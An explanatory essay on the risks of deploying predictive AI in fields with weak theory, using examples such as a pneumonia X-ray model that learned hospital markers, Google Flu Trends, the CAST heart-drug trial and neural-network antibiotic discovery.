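# Predictive AI in sciences with weak theory, and the risks of deploying it before its failures are understood

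## Prediction without explanation: the basic ideas

A predictive model is a system, fitted to past data, that outputs an estimate for a new case without giving reasons. The case may be a protein whose shape nobody has measured, a patient with a cough, or tomorrow's weather over Paris. Engineers build the model by collecting past cases with their outcomes (the training data) and adjusting its internal settings until its outputs closely match those outcomes. They can do this without knowing how the outcomes came about. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of automated research, King (2026) ranks prediction as the most visible success of AI in science and observes that neural networks often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally preferred. Some of the newest systems are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then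 adapt to many tasks.

An accurate prediction is useful even if no one can explain it, so researchers, hospitals and companies use many models whose predictions they cannot explain. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain says that people build up "intellectual debt" when they use answers before they can explain them. It is hard to know how long such a model will stay accurate. It can pass every test its developers run and then fail when a hospital relies on it, and without an explanation, people may have little warning.

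### Where theory is weak

A field has weak theory when no accepted explanation lets researchers predict, accurately enough to be useful, what will happen in conditions not yet observed. Much of cell biology is like this. A biologist who switches off a gene can measure which other genes become more or less active, but she has no equation that would have let her calculate the result beforehand. Psychologists and economists likewise have many theories of how people decide, but none that lets them reliably predict what a given person will do in a new situation.

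Protein folding, by contrast, has a sound theory that is hard to apply. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Physicists know the forces between its atoms well, but following every atom through the fold takes more computation than is practical for most proteins. Known physics can still rule out wrong answers, such as a structure with two atoms in the same place, even where it cannot supply the right one.

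Weather forecasting has strong theory behind it. Forecasting centres use supercomputers every day to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, so a model fitted to past weather can be compared with a good existing forecast. The next day's measurements show which was closer. There is no equally good alternative to compare with a model of gene responses, and checking one of its predictions takes a laboratory experiment. Success in forecasting the weather is therefore rather weak evidence that a similar method will succeed with cells.

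### What an explanation adds

The main example in The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the action potential, the electrical pulse by which a nerve cell signals. Their equations, which have four variables, predicted the shape of the pulse. They also explained how it arises. Sodium rushes into the cell, potassium flows out more slowly, and the two flows together produce the pulse.

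That explanation lets a physiologist do two things she couldn't do with only a catalogue of recorded pulses. She can tell where the prediction should hold, which is in cells whose membranes have channels of this sort, and she has reason to doubt it elsewhere. She can also work out the effects of an intervention, for example by using the equations to predict what a drug that blocks the sodium channels will do before anyone has tried it.

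Even when predictions are already good, an explanation can be useful because it can apply to a wider range of phenomena. The Transmitter acknowledges that the public pays for science because of drugs and treatments, and would probably not mind if those arrived without understanding. Astronomers in the tradition of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions for a thousand years by stacking circles upon circles, and Newton's law of gravitation at first hardly improved on their accuracy. But Newton's law also covered falling apples and the tides, whereas a neural network that researchers trained on simulated orbits gave accurate positions and no usable law of force.

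McCormick (2026), in *Position*, a paper on machine learning in scientific discovery, argues that more data will generally not lead a model to the right explanation, because many incompatible mechanisms can produce the same observations. In his terms, the data identify the answer to a question only when every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives that same answer. His example is the miasma theory, which attributed disease to bad air. Foul smells and stagnant water predicted outbreaks, and cleaning up a town often improved its health, so the records fitted the miasma and germ theories about equally well. More records of the same kind might not have settled the matter. The two theories predict different results from an intervention that removes the smell but leaves the microbes, and a model fitted to smells and deaths would not reveal that difference.

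### What a held-out test can and cannot establish

The standard way to test a predictive model is to set some cases aside before training and to try the finished model on them. Since the model has never met these held-out cases, it cannot succeed by having memorised them. The test estimates a quantity that statisticians call the expected error or risk:

R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the model, X is the input (an X-ray, say), and Y is the true outcome. P is the distribution the cases come from, which describes how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. The loss measures how wrong an output is. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. E_P is the average over all cases from P. The average loss on the held-out cases approximates R_P, and the approximation improves as the number of cases grows. If a model errs on 10% of 1,000 randomly chosen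 held-out cases, its true error rate on cases from P is very probably within two percentage points of that.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, a draft paper on the safety of neural networks, denies that a test can do even this much. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin, and argues that if it passes 120 tests, nothing follows about the problems not tested. That goes too far. If the tester drew the 120 problems at random and the program got them all right, she can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 2.5% of problems drawn in the same way, even without a theory of the table. But she does not know where any wrong entries are, so Worden is right that her test gives no assurance to someone who multiplies much larger numbers than she tried.

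Users of a model are often in that second position. Let Q be the distribution of the cases they will meet. Any difference between Q and the distribution P of the training and test cases is a distribution shift, and the error that matters to the users is R_Q(f), the same average taken over Q. A low R_P sets no limit on R_Q. Two worlds could have the same correct answers for every case P can produce and different answers for all the others. Their training data would be identical, and so would the resulting model and its test score, but on the other cases the model might always be right in one world and always wrong in the other. McCormick gives a formal version of this argument, in which data that occupy only a thin region of the possible inputs do not determine a flexible model's behaviour outside that region without further assumptions.

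With an assumption that ties Q to P, a limit becomes available. Suppose that no kind of case, input and outcome taken together, is more than B times as common under Q as under P. Each kind of mistake then adds to R_Q at most B times what it adds to R_P, so that

R_Q(f) ≤ B × R_P(f).

The held-out test gives R_P but no information about B, which has to be estimated from knowledge of the two settings. If Q contains cases that never occur under P, no finite B exists.

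### An invented example with two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of chest X-rays to a training set, and 90% of the patients are ill at the first hospital but only 10% at the second. Each hospital's equipment leaves its own small mark in the corner of the image. A model that detects only the mark, and outputs "ill" for the first hospital and "healthy" for the second, is right 90% of the time. Its accuracy is the same on held-out images because they come from the same two hospitals, and a held-out set ten times larger would give the same result.

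Suppose that half the patients at each hospital are now ill. The mark no longer helps to predict illness, and the model is right only 50% of the time. The link between mark and illness was a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable connection with it, and so fails when conditions change. The new error rate is exactly the bound. Healthy patients at the first hospital went from 5% of all cases to 25%, so B is 5, and five times the old error rate of 10% is 50%.

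The AUROC, the measure that medical studies usually report, would not have revealed the fault. The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In 81% of such pairs, the ill patient is at the first hospital and the healthy one is at the second, so the mark-reading model ranks them correctly. Another 18% are ties. The model's AUROC is therefore 0.90, which many would accept for a medical test.

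Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the patients to whom it gives a 90% chance of illness are ill. A model that outputs 90% for every image from the first hospital and 10% for every image from the second is also perfectly calibrated, because those are the hospitals' rates of illness. Two comparisons show that it has only learned to tell the hospitals apart. Its AUROC within either hospital is 0.5, and it does no better than a simple baseline, a crude method that a complex model must beat to show that it has learned something. Here, the baseline would use only the hospital's name from the file and ignore the image.

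### The same fault in real X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports something close to this in practice. The team assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiologists' reports suggested pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained a neural network with about seven million settings on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and kept the Indiana images for external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place not used to build it.

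The model reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. After outside review, the team added a baseline that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. This baseline scored 0.861 on the mixed set from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The team also trained a second network to identify where an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of a typical image were each enough to identify the hospital.

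The network had still learned something about detecting pneumonia. Its AUROC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, whereas the mark-reading model in the invented example would score 0.5 at either. The Indiana result is therefore no worse than the results inside single hospitals. The 0.931 was misleading because it reflected both how well the network detected pneumonia and how well it recognized hospitals.

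To test this interpretation, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate stayed at 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
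| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal, the internal and Indiana scores agreed. As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the internal score rose but the Indiana score did not. The Indiana scores fell as the imbalance grew, so the shortcut may also keep the model from learning as much about the illness itself, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error there are wide.

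Calibration worsened more than ranking when models were tested at a different hospital. In a plot of observed frequency against predicted probability, a well-calibrated model gives a line of slope 1. Across the pairings of training and test hospital, the slopes ranged from 0.047, for a model trained at Mount Sinai and tested on NIH images, to 10.4, for a model trained at the NIH and tested on Mount Sinai images. A doctor at the NIH who took the first model's percentages literally would have suspected disease in many healthy people.

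Training and testing in a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia (41.1% and 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Zech and colleagues also describe a shortcut that external validation could miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to find the tube. That pattern could hold in every hospital, but the model would still be useless for patients who have not yet been treated.

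Later work has tried to train models not to use such shortcuts. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model that was penalised during training for relying on the direction from which the X-ray was taken, which improved its results at an outside hospital. The method deals only with shortcuts that someone has already thought of. In *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia*, researchers took models that did well on a public set of children's X-rays from Guangzhou and tested them on images from a hospital in Hainan. The average F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases with false alarms, fell by up to 0.19. A shift can affect the recorded outcomes as well as the images, and part of this drop may reflect how the Hainan hospital made its diagnoses, which included testing for the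 germ itself.

### "Correlation is enough"

Ten years before the X-ray study, Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of *Wired*, argued in *The End of Theory* (2008) that with enough data the usual cycle of hypothesis, model and test was becoming obsolete. He wrote that "correlation is enough" and that science could advance without "any mechanistic explanation at all." Google ranked web pages by the statistics of the links between them, without explaining why one page was better than another, and took a similar approach to translation. Anderson thought biology would follow. He cited the geneticist Craig Venter, who had sequenced DNA from seawater and air and found thousands of unknown species, about which he knew almost nothing except that their sequences matched no others on record.

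This was nearly right for the work Google was doing. Tomorrow's searches resemble today's, engineers can refit the system whenever searches drift, and a bad result wastes a few seconds of the user's time. Where Q stays close to P and errors do little harm, a low R_P is most of what people need. Anderson applied the conclusion to science, where people want to know about conditions nobody has tried and about the effects of their own interventions. Theory also shapes which data scientists have. A week later, the physicist Sean Carroll replied in *What Good is a Theory?* (2008) with the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which would produce about ten petabytes of data a second and store about fifteen a year. Physicists had to decide within moments which collisions to keep, and it is hard to see how they could do so without some idea of what they were looking for.

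In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like illness. The official count, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ran about two weeks behind. According to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, Google's engineers compared 50 million common queries with the CDC's past figures, kept the 45 that matched best, and combined them in a simple linear formula. They used no theory of why people search. With 50 million candidates and only 1,152 official data points to match, many queries were bound to fit by chance. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season.

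Flu Trends did well in its early tests. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports that its estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in the national figures during the years Google had used to fit the formula, and that the match stayed close in the validation period that followed. Flu Trends then passed a prospective test, in which the outcomes were not yet known when the predictions were made. From May 2008 to March 2009, the estimates still accounted for at least 75% of the variation. All these periods had ordinary winter flu. In spring 2009 a new strain, H1N1, caused a pandemic outside the usual season, and Flu Trends missed it, evidently because some of the 45 queries had been tracking winter rather than flu. That September, Google released a revised formula that drew on data from the pandemic's first months (Cook, Conrad and colleagues,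 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*).

The revised version erred in the other direction, overestimating the share of doctor visits due to flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, at times by more than 50%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research report *Director Emeritus Gerd Gigerenzer*. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Changes to the search engine are a more likely cause than press coverage, which may have led healthy people to search for flu but had not caused comparable errors during earlier flu scares. From 2011 Google suggested additional search terms, and from 2012 it offered possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu, which would mean that Google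 was itself changing the distribution of searches on which its model depended.

A simple baseline would have revealed the weakness early. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, found that using the latest official figure as the forecast for the coming week predicted flu visits more accurately than Flu Trends did. Gigerenzer, one of the paper's authors, has long argued for simple rules, but the comparison is easy to repeat, and other analysts had already reached much the same result with CDC figures that were three weeks old. Combining search data with old official figures worked better than using either alone, but Google had offered the search data as a standalone estimate.

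Throughout this period, health officials also had the CDC's own counts, and they could see from each report how far off Google's estimate for that week had been. After two more revisions, Google closed the public site in August 2015. Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced that the company would instead support institutions specialising in infectious disease.

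## Drugs used before anyone knew how they worked

The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, lists its mechanism of action as unknown. Regulators approved the drug because trials had shown that it worked. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) uses modafinil to introduce the idea in its title. Zittrain explains that drug companies have long looked for medicines by trial and error. They test new substances on animals, move the promising ones on to people, and learn the mechanism later, if at all. Like a borrower, society gets the benefit straight away but carries a risk until someone explains how the drug works. Zittrain thinks this debt is often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked.

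### Aspirin

Aspirin, Zittrain's best-known example, dates from 1897. The Nobel Prize's page *John R. Vane* says that Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin stops the body from forming prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that take part in pain, fever and inflammation. Vane shared the 1982 Nobel Prize in medicine, and the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet's *Press release* (1982) credits him with clarifying how aspirin acts. In 1975 three other researchers identified the enzyme that aspirin blocks, according to Proteopedia's *Aspirin effects on COX aka PGHS*. Zittrain says nobody explained aspirin until 1995, but that date is about a quarter of a century too late. His source, the University of Chicago Chronicle's *How aspirin works* (1995), is about a team led by the biochemist Michael Garavito that worked out the chemistry after these discoveries. Aspirin splits in two, and one part sticks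 permanently inside a tunnel in the enzyme, where it keeps the raw material for prostaglandins from reaching the enzyme's core.

Aspirin's mechanism therefore went unexplained for 74 years rather than 98, and researchers worked it out in stages that were useful for different things. Vane's finding explained why aspirin can cause ulcers, since the prostaglandins it blocks also protect the stomach. Later work on the enzyme's structure gave chemists an idea for a better drug. The body has two forms of the enzyme, one that does routine work such as protecting the stomach and one that cells make during inflammation, and Garavito hoped for a drug that would block only the second.

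Companies brought such drugs to market within a few years. Merck withdrew one of them, rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx), in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Knowing how aspirin worked had helped chemists decide what to make, but finding out whether the drug was safe still required a trial.

### How a trial stands in for a mechanism

Companies test a new drug in stages. After work on cells and animals, they give it to a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. A larger group of patients then takes it, to see whether there are signs of benefit. In the last stage before approval, researchers usually assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random either to the drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, and estimate

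effect = average outcome with the drug − average outcome with the comparison.

In a randomized trial, chance alone decides who gets the drug, so the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, including causes of illness that no one has thought of. If their outcomes differ by more than chance can plausibly explain, the drug caused the difference. This reasoning doesn't require knowing how the drug works, so regulators can approve a medicine whose mechanism is unknown.

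A drug trial's result applies to people like those who took part, at the dose they took, for about as long as researchers followed them. A twelve-week trial of a painkiller in adults contains no data on children, on twice the dose, or on ten years of use. Doctors often extend trial results, but they need a further reason to think new patients will respond as the trial's patients did, and a known mechanism is often the best reason available. A doctor who knows that the kidneys remove a drug from the blood will be careful with patients whose kidneys are failing, even if the trial included no such patients.

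### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s doctors had an explanation for why some drugs should help heart patients, but it misled them. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, and survivors often have extra beats, in which one of the lower chambers contracts too early. Survivors with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and an extra beat can set off the chaotic electrical activity that stops the heart. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats very well, so doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would prevent deaths.

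The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes extra beats as a risk factor for sudden death but adds that no one knew whether treating them reduced the risk. The extra beats might have been a cause of the deaths or just another result of the damage to the heart. Assuming they were a cause repeated the mistake of miasma theorists, who thought foul smells caused disease.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 and recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. Investigators assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only if a drug could suppress their extra beats, so the treatment worked as designed for everyone who took part. In April 1989 they stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), lists the deaths after an average of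 ten months, and NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the same totals.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The difference is 4.8 percentage points, or one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Allowing for chance, the true figure probably lies between 2.5 and 7.2 points. (Many accounts quote the preliminary report instead, which counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on the drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo.)

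Doctors could hardly have discovered this from their own patients. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, were equally common in both groups. Among 20 such patients, a doctor would have seen an average of about 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them. She already knew these patients were in danger, and their heart recordings would have improved on the drugs, so she would probably have blamed the deaths on the original heart attacks.

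The investigators did not know how the drugs killed people, and said so in their final report. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible explanation. Flecainide slows the electrical impulse as it crosses the heart. In muscle that is short of blood, the slowed impulse can loop back and excite the same tissue again, which starts a dangerous rhythm. Doctors did not need this explanation to stop prescribing the drug to such patients.

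The drugs' manufacturers narrowed the approved uses to life-threatening irregular heartbeats, the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported. Nobody knows how many people the drugs had killed outside the trial by then. The book *Deadly Medicine* claimed a very large national toll. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide* tested that claim against American death rates from coronary disease. These fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, with no rise when sales of the drugs were highest. That seems to rule out the 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year that had been suggested, although a toll in the hundreds could easily go unnoticed in national figures.

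Philosophers of medicine disagree about what went wrong. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* (Leefmann, 2021) sets out two readings. Jeremy Howick sees CAST as a warning against reasoning from mechanisms when the body is too complex for anyone to be sure of them. Bennett Holman puts more of the blame on the drug industry. Experts had never agreed that the drugs should be used so widely. The cardiologist Bernard Lown, a leading advocate of the idea that extra beats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. But a conference organised jointly by the companies and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with speakers who mostly favoured the companies' position, accepted suppression of extra beats as sufficient evidence for approval, which was much less expensive to test than an effect on deaths.

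Leefmann assumes for the sake of argument that Holman's history is correct. If it is, Howick's lesson is a little too broad. The companies had run trials before CAST, and those trials correctly showed that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats. Extra heartbeats were a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. The harm came from relying on reasoning about a mechanism in place of a trial that counted deaths.

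The CAST result has since been applied to patients unlike those in the trial. Nearly four in five of its patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack, and only about one in five had a heart that pumped normally or close to it. Guidelines later discouraged flecainide in almost anyone with a structural heart problem, including conditions that CAST didn't cover. Karakasis and colleagues think this excludes some patients whom the drug could help, such as people with stable, mild coronary disease. Their evidence comes mostly from records of patients whom doctors had picked as suitable. But in the largest set of records, people with obstructed arteries did worse on drugs of flecainide's class than on the alternative sotalol. Karakasis and colleagues accept that only new trials can settle the question.

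### The cost of waiting

If doctors had refused to use aspirin until Vane explained it, three generations would have gone without it. The main argument for acting early, for predictive models as much as for drugs, is that delay harms people who could have benefited, even though no one counts them. But waiting for an explanation can take far longer than waiting for a trial. Aspirin went unexplained for 74 years, while CAST had results about two years after it began.

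A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a new treatment either saves s lives a year per 1,000 patients, with probability p, or costs c lives a year per 1,000. A trial would take T years. If doctors start at once and the treatment turns out to be harmful, D years go by before they notice. Starting early then saves more lives on average than waiting for the trial if

p × s × T > (1 − p) × c × D.

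Someone in 1985 might have been 90% sure that flecainide would save 10 lives a year per 1,000 patients. That would have been a large benefit, since only 35 per 1,000 patients on placebo died in ten months of CAST. The trial takes two years, so the left side, the expected lives lost by waiting, is 0.9 × 10 × 2 = 18. There were about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 in CAST, which can serve as a rough yearly figure for c, and four years passed between flecainide's approval and the warning. The right side, the expected deaths from not waiting, is therefore 0.1 × 48 × 4 = 19.2, so waiting would have been slightly better even at 90% confidence.

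Early use looks better when patients have no other hope, which makes s large, and when any harm would show quickly, which makes D small. With the heart drugs, D was large because they suppressed extra heartbeats, which looked like success. D would have been even larger without CAST. Such trials can be harder to recruit for once a treatment is in wide use, because doctors and patients may be reluctant to join one in which half the participants go without it.

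### London's case for tested accuracy

In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied this reasoning to medical AI. He argued that doctors routinely rely on unexplained results, in reply to critics who said they should not rely on a system that cannot give reasons for its output. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. When a doctor judges how an elderly patient with three other illnesses will respond to a drug, her reasoning is often as hard for others to inspect as an AI system's. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, a paper that opposes most uses of opaque AI by doctors, treats London's argument as the best objection to its own view.

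London also thinks that theories in medicine have a poor record. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because of a theory about how the disease came back that a series of trials eventually showed to be false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although there was a rationale for each. He concludes that medical tools should be judged mainly by how accurate they are in careful tests, compared with the alternatives. A general preference for simple models is, in his words, a "lethal prejudice" if patients die because a hospital chose a simpler and less accurate one.

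His description of medicine is hard to dispute, and CAST supports it. Some critics accept it but object on other grounds. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that when a system helps to decide who gets a scarce treatment, a fair procedure requires an explanation, however accurate the system may be. Another objection is that a model helps a patient only through what a doctor does with its output, and a doctor who can see what a prediction rests on may be better at noticing when to ignore it. A slightly less accurate but explainable model could therefore lead to better care, and a trial can measure whether it does.

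### Rudin's case for models people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of past arrests. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest about as accurately. Long questionnaires also make mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, and the errors are independent, almost three-quarters of defendants will have at least one error in their file.

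Researchers can also improve a model by reading it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included accounting data on cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by using a readable model to find and correct errors in the data.

Many developers keep a complex model and add a second one to explain it. Rudin thinks these explanations can mislead. If the second model matched the first perfectly, the first would be unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. Even a model that matches well may use different information. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American data, so an explanatory model could use race to reproduce the outputs of a system that doesn't.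 For images, a common method highlights the regions that influenced the output. In one of Rudin's examples, it highlights almost the same regions of a picture when explaining the label "husky" as when explaining the label "flute".

London and Rudin disagree less than their titles suggest. London objects to giving up accuracy for simplicity, and Rudin says that people seldom have to. London's argument gives no reason to prefer COMPAS to a three-rule model that does as well. They disagree about cases where the complex model is more accurate. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains with images, but she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too, and she reports that she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Her experience is mainly with tables of meaningful quantities, so it is weaker evidence about scans or molecules.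 Researchers can settle the dispute in a particular case fairly easily by fitting a good simple model to the same data and comparing the two models on new cases.

### Zittrain on debts that compound

London and Rudin both write about one model at a time, while Zittrain worries about what happens when there are many. Drugs pose a similar problem because they can interact when a patient takes several at once. Ten drugs can be combined in 45 pairs, or in 1,013 ways if larger combinations count too. With 20 drugs, the total is over a million. No company can run a trial for each combination, so doctors learn about many bad ones only after patients have taken them. Without knowing how the drugs work, researchers have no obvious place to start looking. Knowing the mechanisms can narrow the search, for example to pairs broken down by the same liver enzyme.

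Models can interact in the same way when the output of one becomes an input to another. Zittrain gives the example of two Amazon booksellers in 2011 that used simple pricing rules. One set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each rule was reasonable by itself, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.27, in every round, and a secondhand book about flies reached $1.7 million. A book that started at $50 would reach that price in 44 rounds. Anyone who saw both rules could have predicted this with simple arithmetic, but if each seller had used a neural network that nobody could read, the problem would first have become visible in the price itself.

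The example is harmless, and it shows that interactions can go wrong even when every part is simple. Zittrain does not show how often this happens with predictive models, and his argument is better read as a reason to keep records than as a forecast. He proposes a public balance sheet listing where people rely on unexplained answers, and suggests that companies deposit their data and algorithms where academics can examine them. Researchers could then look first for the explanations that matter most.

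### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, and the human body changes very slowly, so a drug trial in one city is good evidence about patients in another. By contrast, a predictive model's performance can drop badly when it moves to another hospital in the same city, according to a reply to London's argument quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate. The X-ray model that learned to recognise hospitals shows how this happens. The conditions in which a drug is used also change. Doctors now reopen blocked arteries in many more heart-attack patients than they did in the 1980s, which is partly why cardiologists are arguing about flecainide again. But that change took decades, whereas a hospital can replace its scanners or record-keeping software in a weekend.

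Developers also retrain models on new data, and *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* points out that the result can depend on tiny details of the training data, including the order of the examples. No one can predict what the retrained model will be like. A drug company that altered its molecule would have to test it again, and the same reasoning suggests that a retrained model needs a new test, however good the old test was.

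London's use of aspirin and lithium has a further problem. Doctors know that patients who take these drugs get better, but they usually know only that a predictive model's predictions are accurate, which is a surrogate endpoint. A high AUROC is like the evidence for flecainide before 1987, which showed that the drug suppressed extra beats but not that it helped patients. Matching the evidence for lithium requires an outcome trial, which compares how patients fare with and without the model. Researchers have run such trials for some hospital alert systems, but hospitals often adopt models on the strength of accuracy figures alone. London's argument therefore supports opaque tools that have passed an outcome trial much more strongly than those that haven't.

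### Antibiotics found by neural network

In the search for new antibiotics, a wrong prediction does very little harm. A researcher buys the predicted molecule, adds it to a dish of bacteria, and sees the next day that the bacteria are still growing. In the inequality above, c is the price of one laboratory assay and D is about a day. Nobody needs to trust or understand the model, because no patient is given the molecule until it has been through many other tests.

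Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues showed how well this can work in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020). In an ordinary screen, they tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and found that 120 of them (5.1%) stopped it from growing. They then trained a neural network on these results. The network represents each molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. It starts with a simple description of each atom, repeatedly updates it with information from the neighbouring atoms, and then combines the descriptions into a single score for the molecule. On held-out molecules it had an AUROC of about 0.90.

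The team then applied the network to a library of about 6,000 molecules that companies had already developed for other purposes. Of the 99 with the highest scores, 51 stopped *E. coli* from growing, compared with two of the 63 with the lowest scores. The 52% hit rate is ten times that of the original screen, but this comparison probably overstates the network's accuracy, because a library of existing drugs includes relatives of known antibiotics that are easy to recognise. For a harder test, the team chose 23 molecules from a database of more than 107 million that scored well and did not resemble known antibiotics. Eight of them worked against at least one kind of bacterium.

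The most promising molecule from the drug library had once been studied as a treatment for diabetes. The team named it halicin. It killed a range of dangerous bacteria in the laboratory, including some that resist most existing drugs, and it cured infections in mice. The team investigated how it worked only after finding it. Halicin appears to disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria need to make energy. The network contributed nothing to this explanation, but the team had worked it out by the time they published the discovery.

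A network that only scores molecules doesn't show chemists what the high-scoring ones have in common. Felix Wong, Collins and colleagues tried to find this out in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, published in *Nature*. They tested 39,312 molecules against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections, and found 512 (1.3%) that worked. They also measured which molecules were toxic to human cells, since an antibiotic must kill bacteria without poisoning the patient. Networks trained on these results then scored about 12 million molecules. For those with high scores, an algorithm removed atoms and bonds step by step to find the smallest fragment that the network would still score highly. Molecules that shared a fragment might belong to a new family of antibiotics.

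The team bought and tested 283 molecules. Two from one such family killed strains of the bacterium that resist the standard drugs, and one of them reduced infections in mice. Rudin's objection to added explanations still applies, since a high-scoring fragment is not necessarily what the network was responding to in the whole molecule. But the objection matters much less here than it would in a courtroom, because the chemists used the fragments as suggestions about what to test, and a misleading one would have meant running a few more assays.

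Denise Catacutan, Stokes and colleagues used a model to form a hypothesis about how the antibiotic enterololin works, which they describe in *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic* (2025). They found the molecule through an ordinary laboratory screen of 10,747 substances. It attacks a group of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli* and leaves most others alone, which could make it useful for people with Crohn's disease, whose gut bacteria are often already disturbed. The model, DiffDock, predicts where a small molecule will attach to a protein. It predicted that enterololin attaches to LolCDE, a group of proteins that *E. coli* uses to move fatty proteins to its outer membrane.

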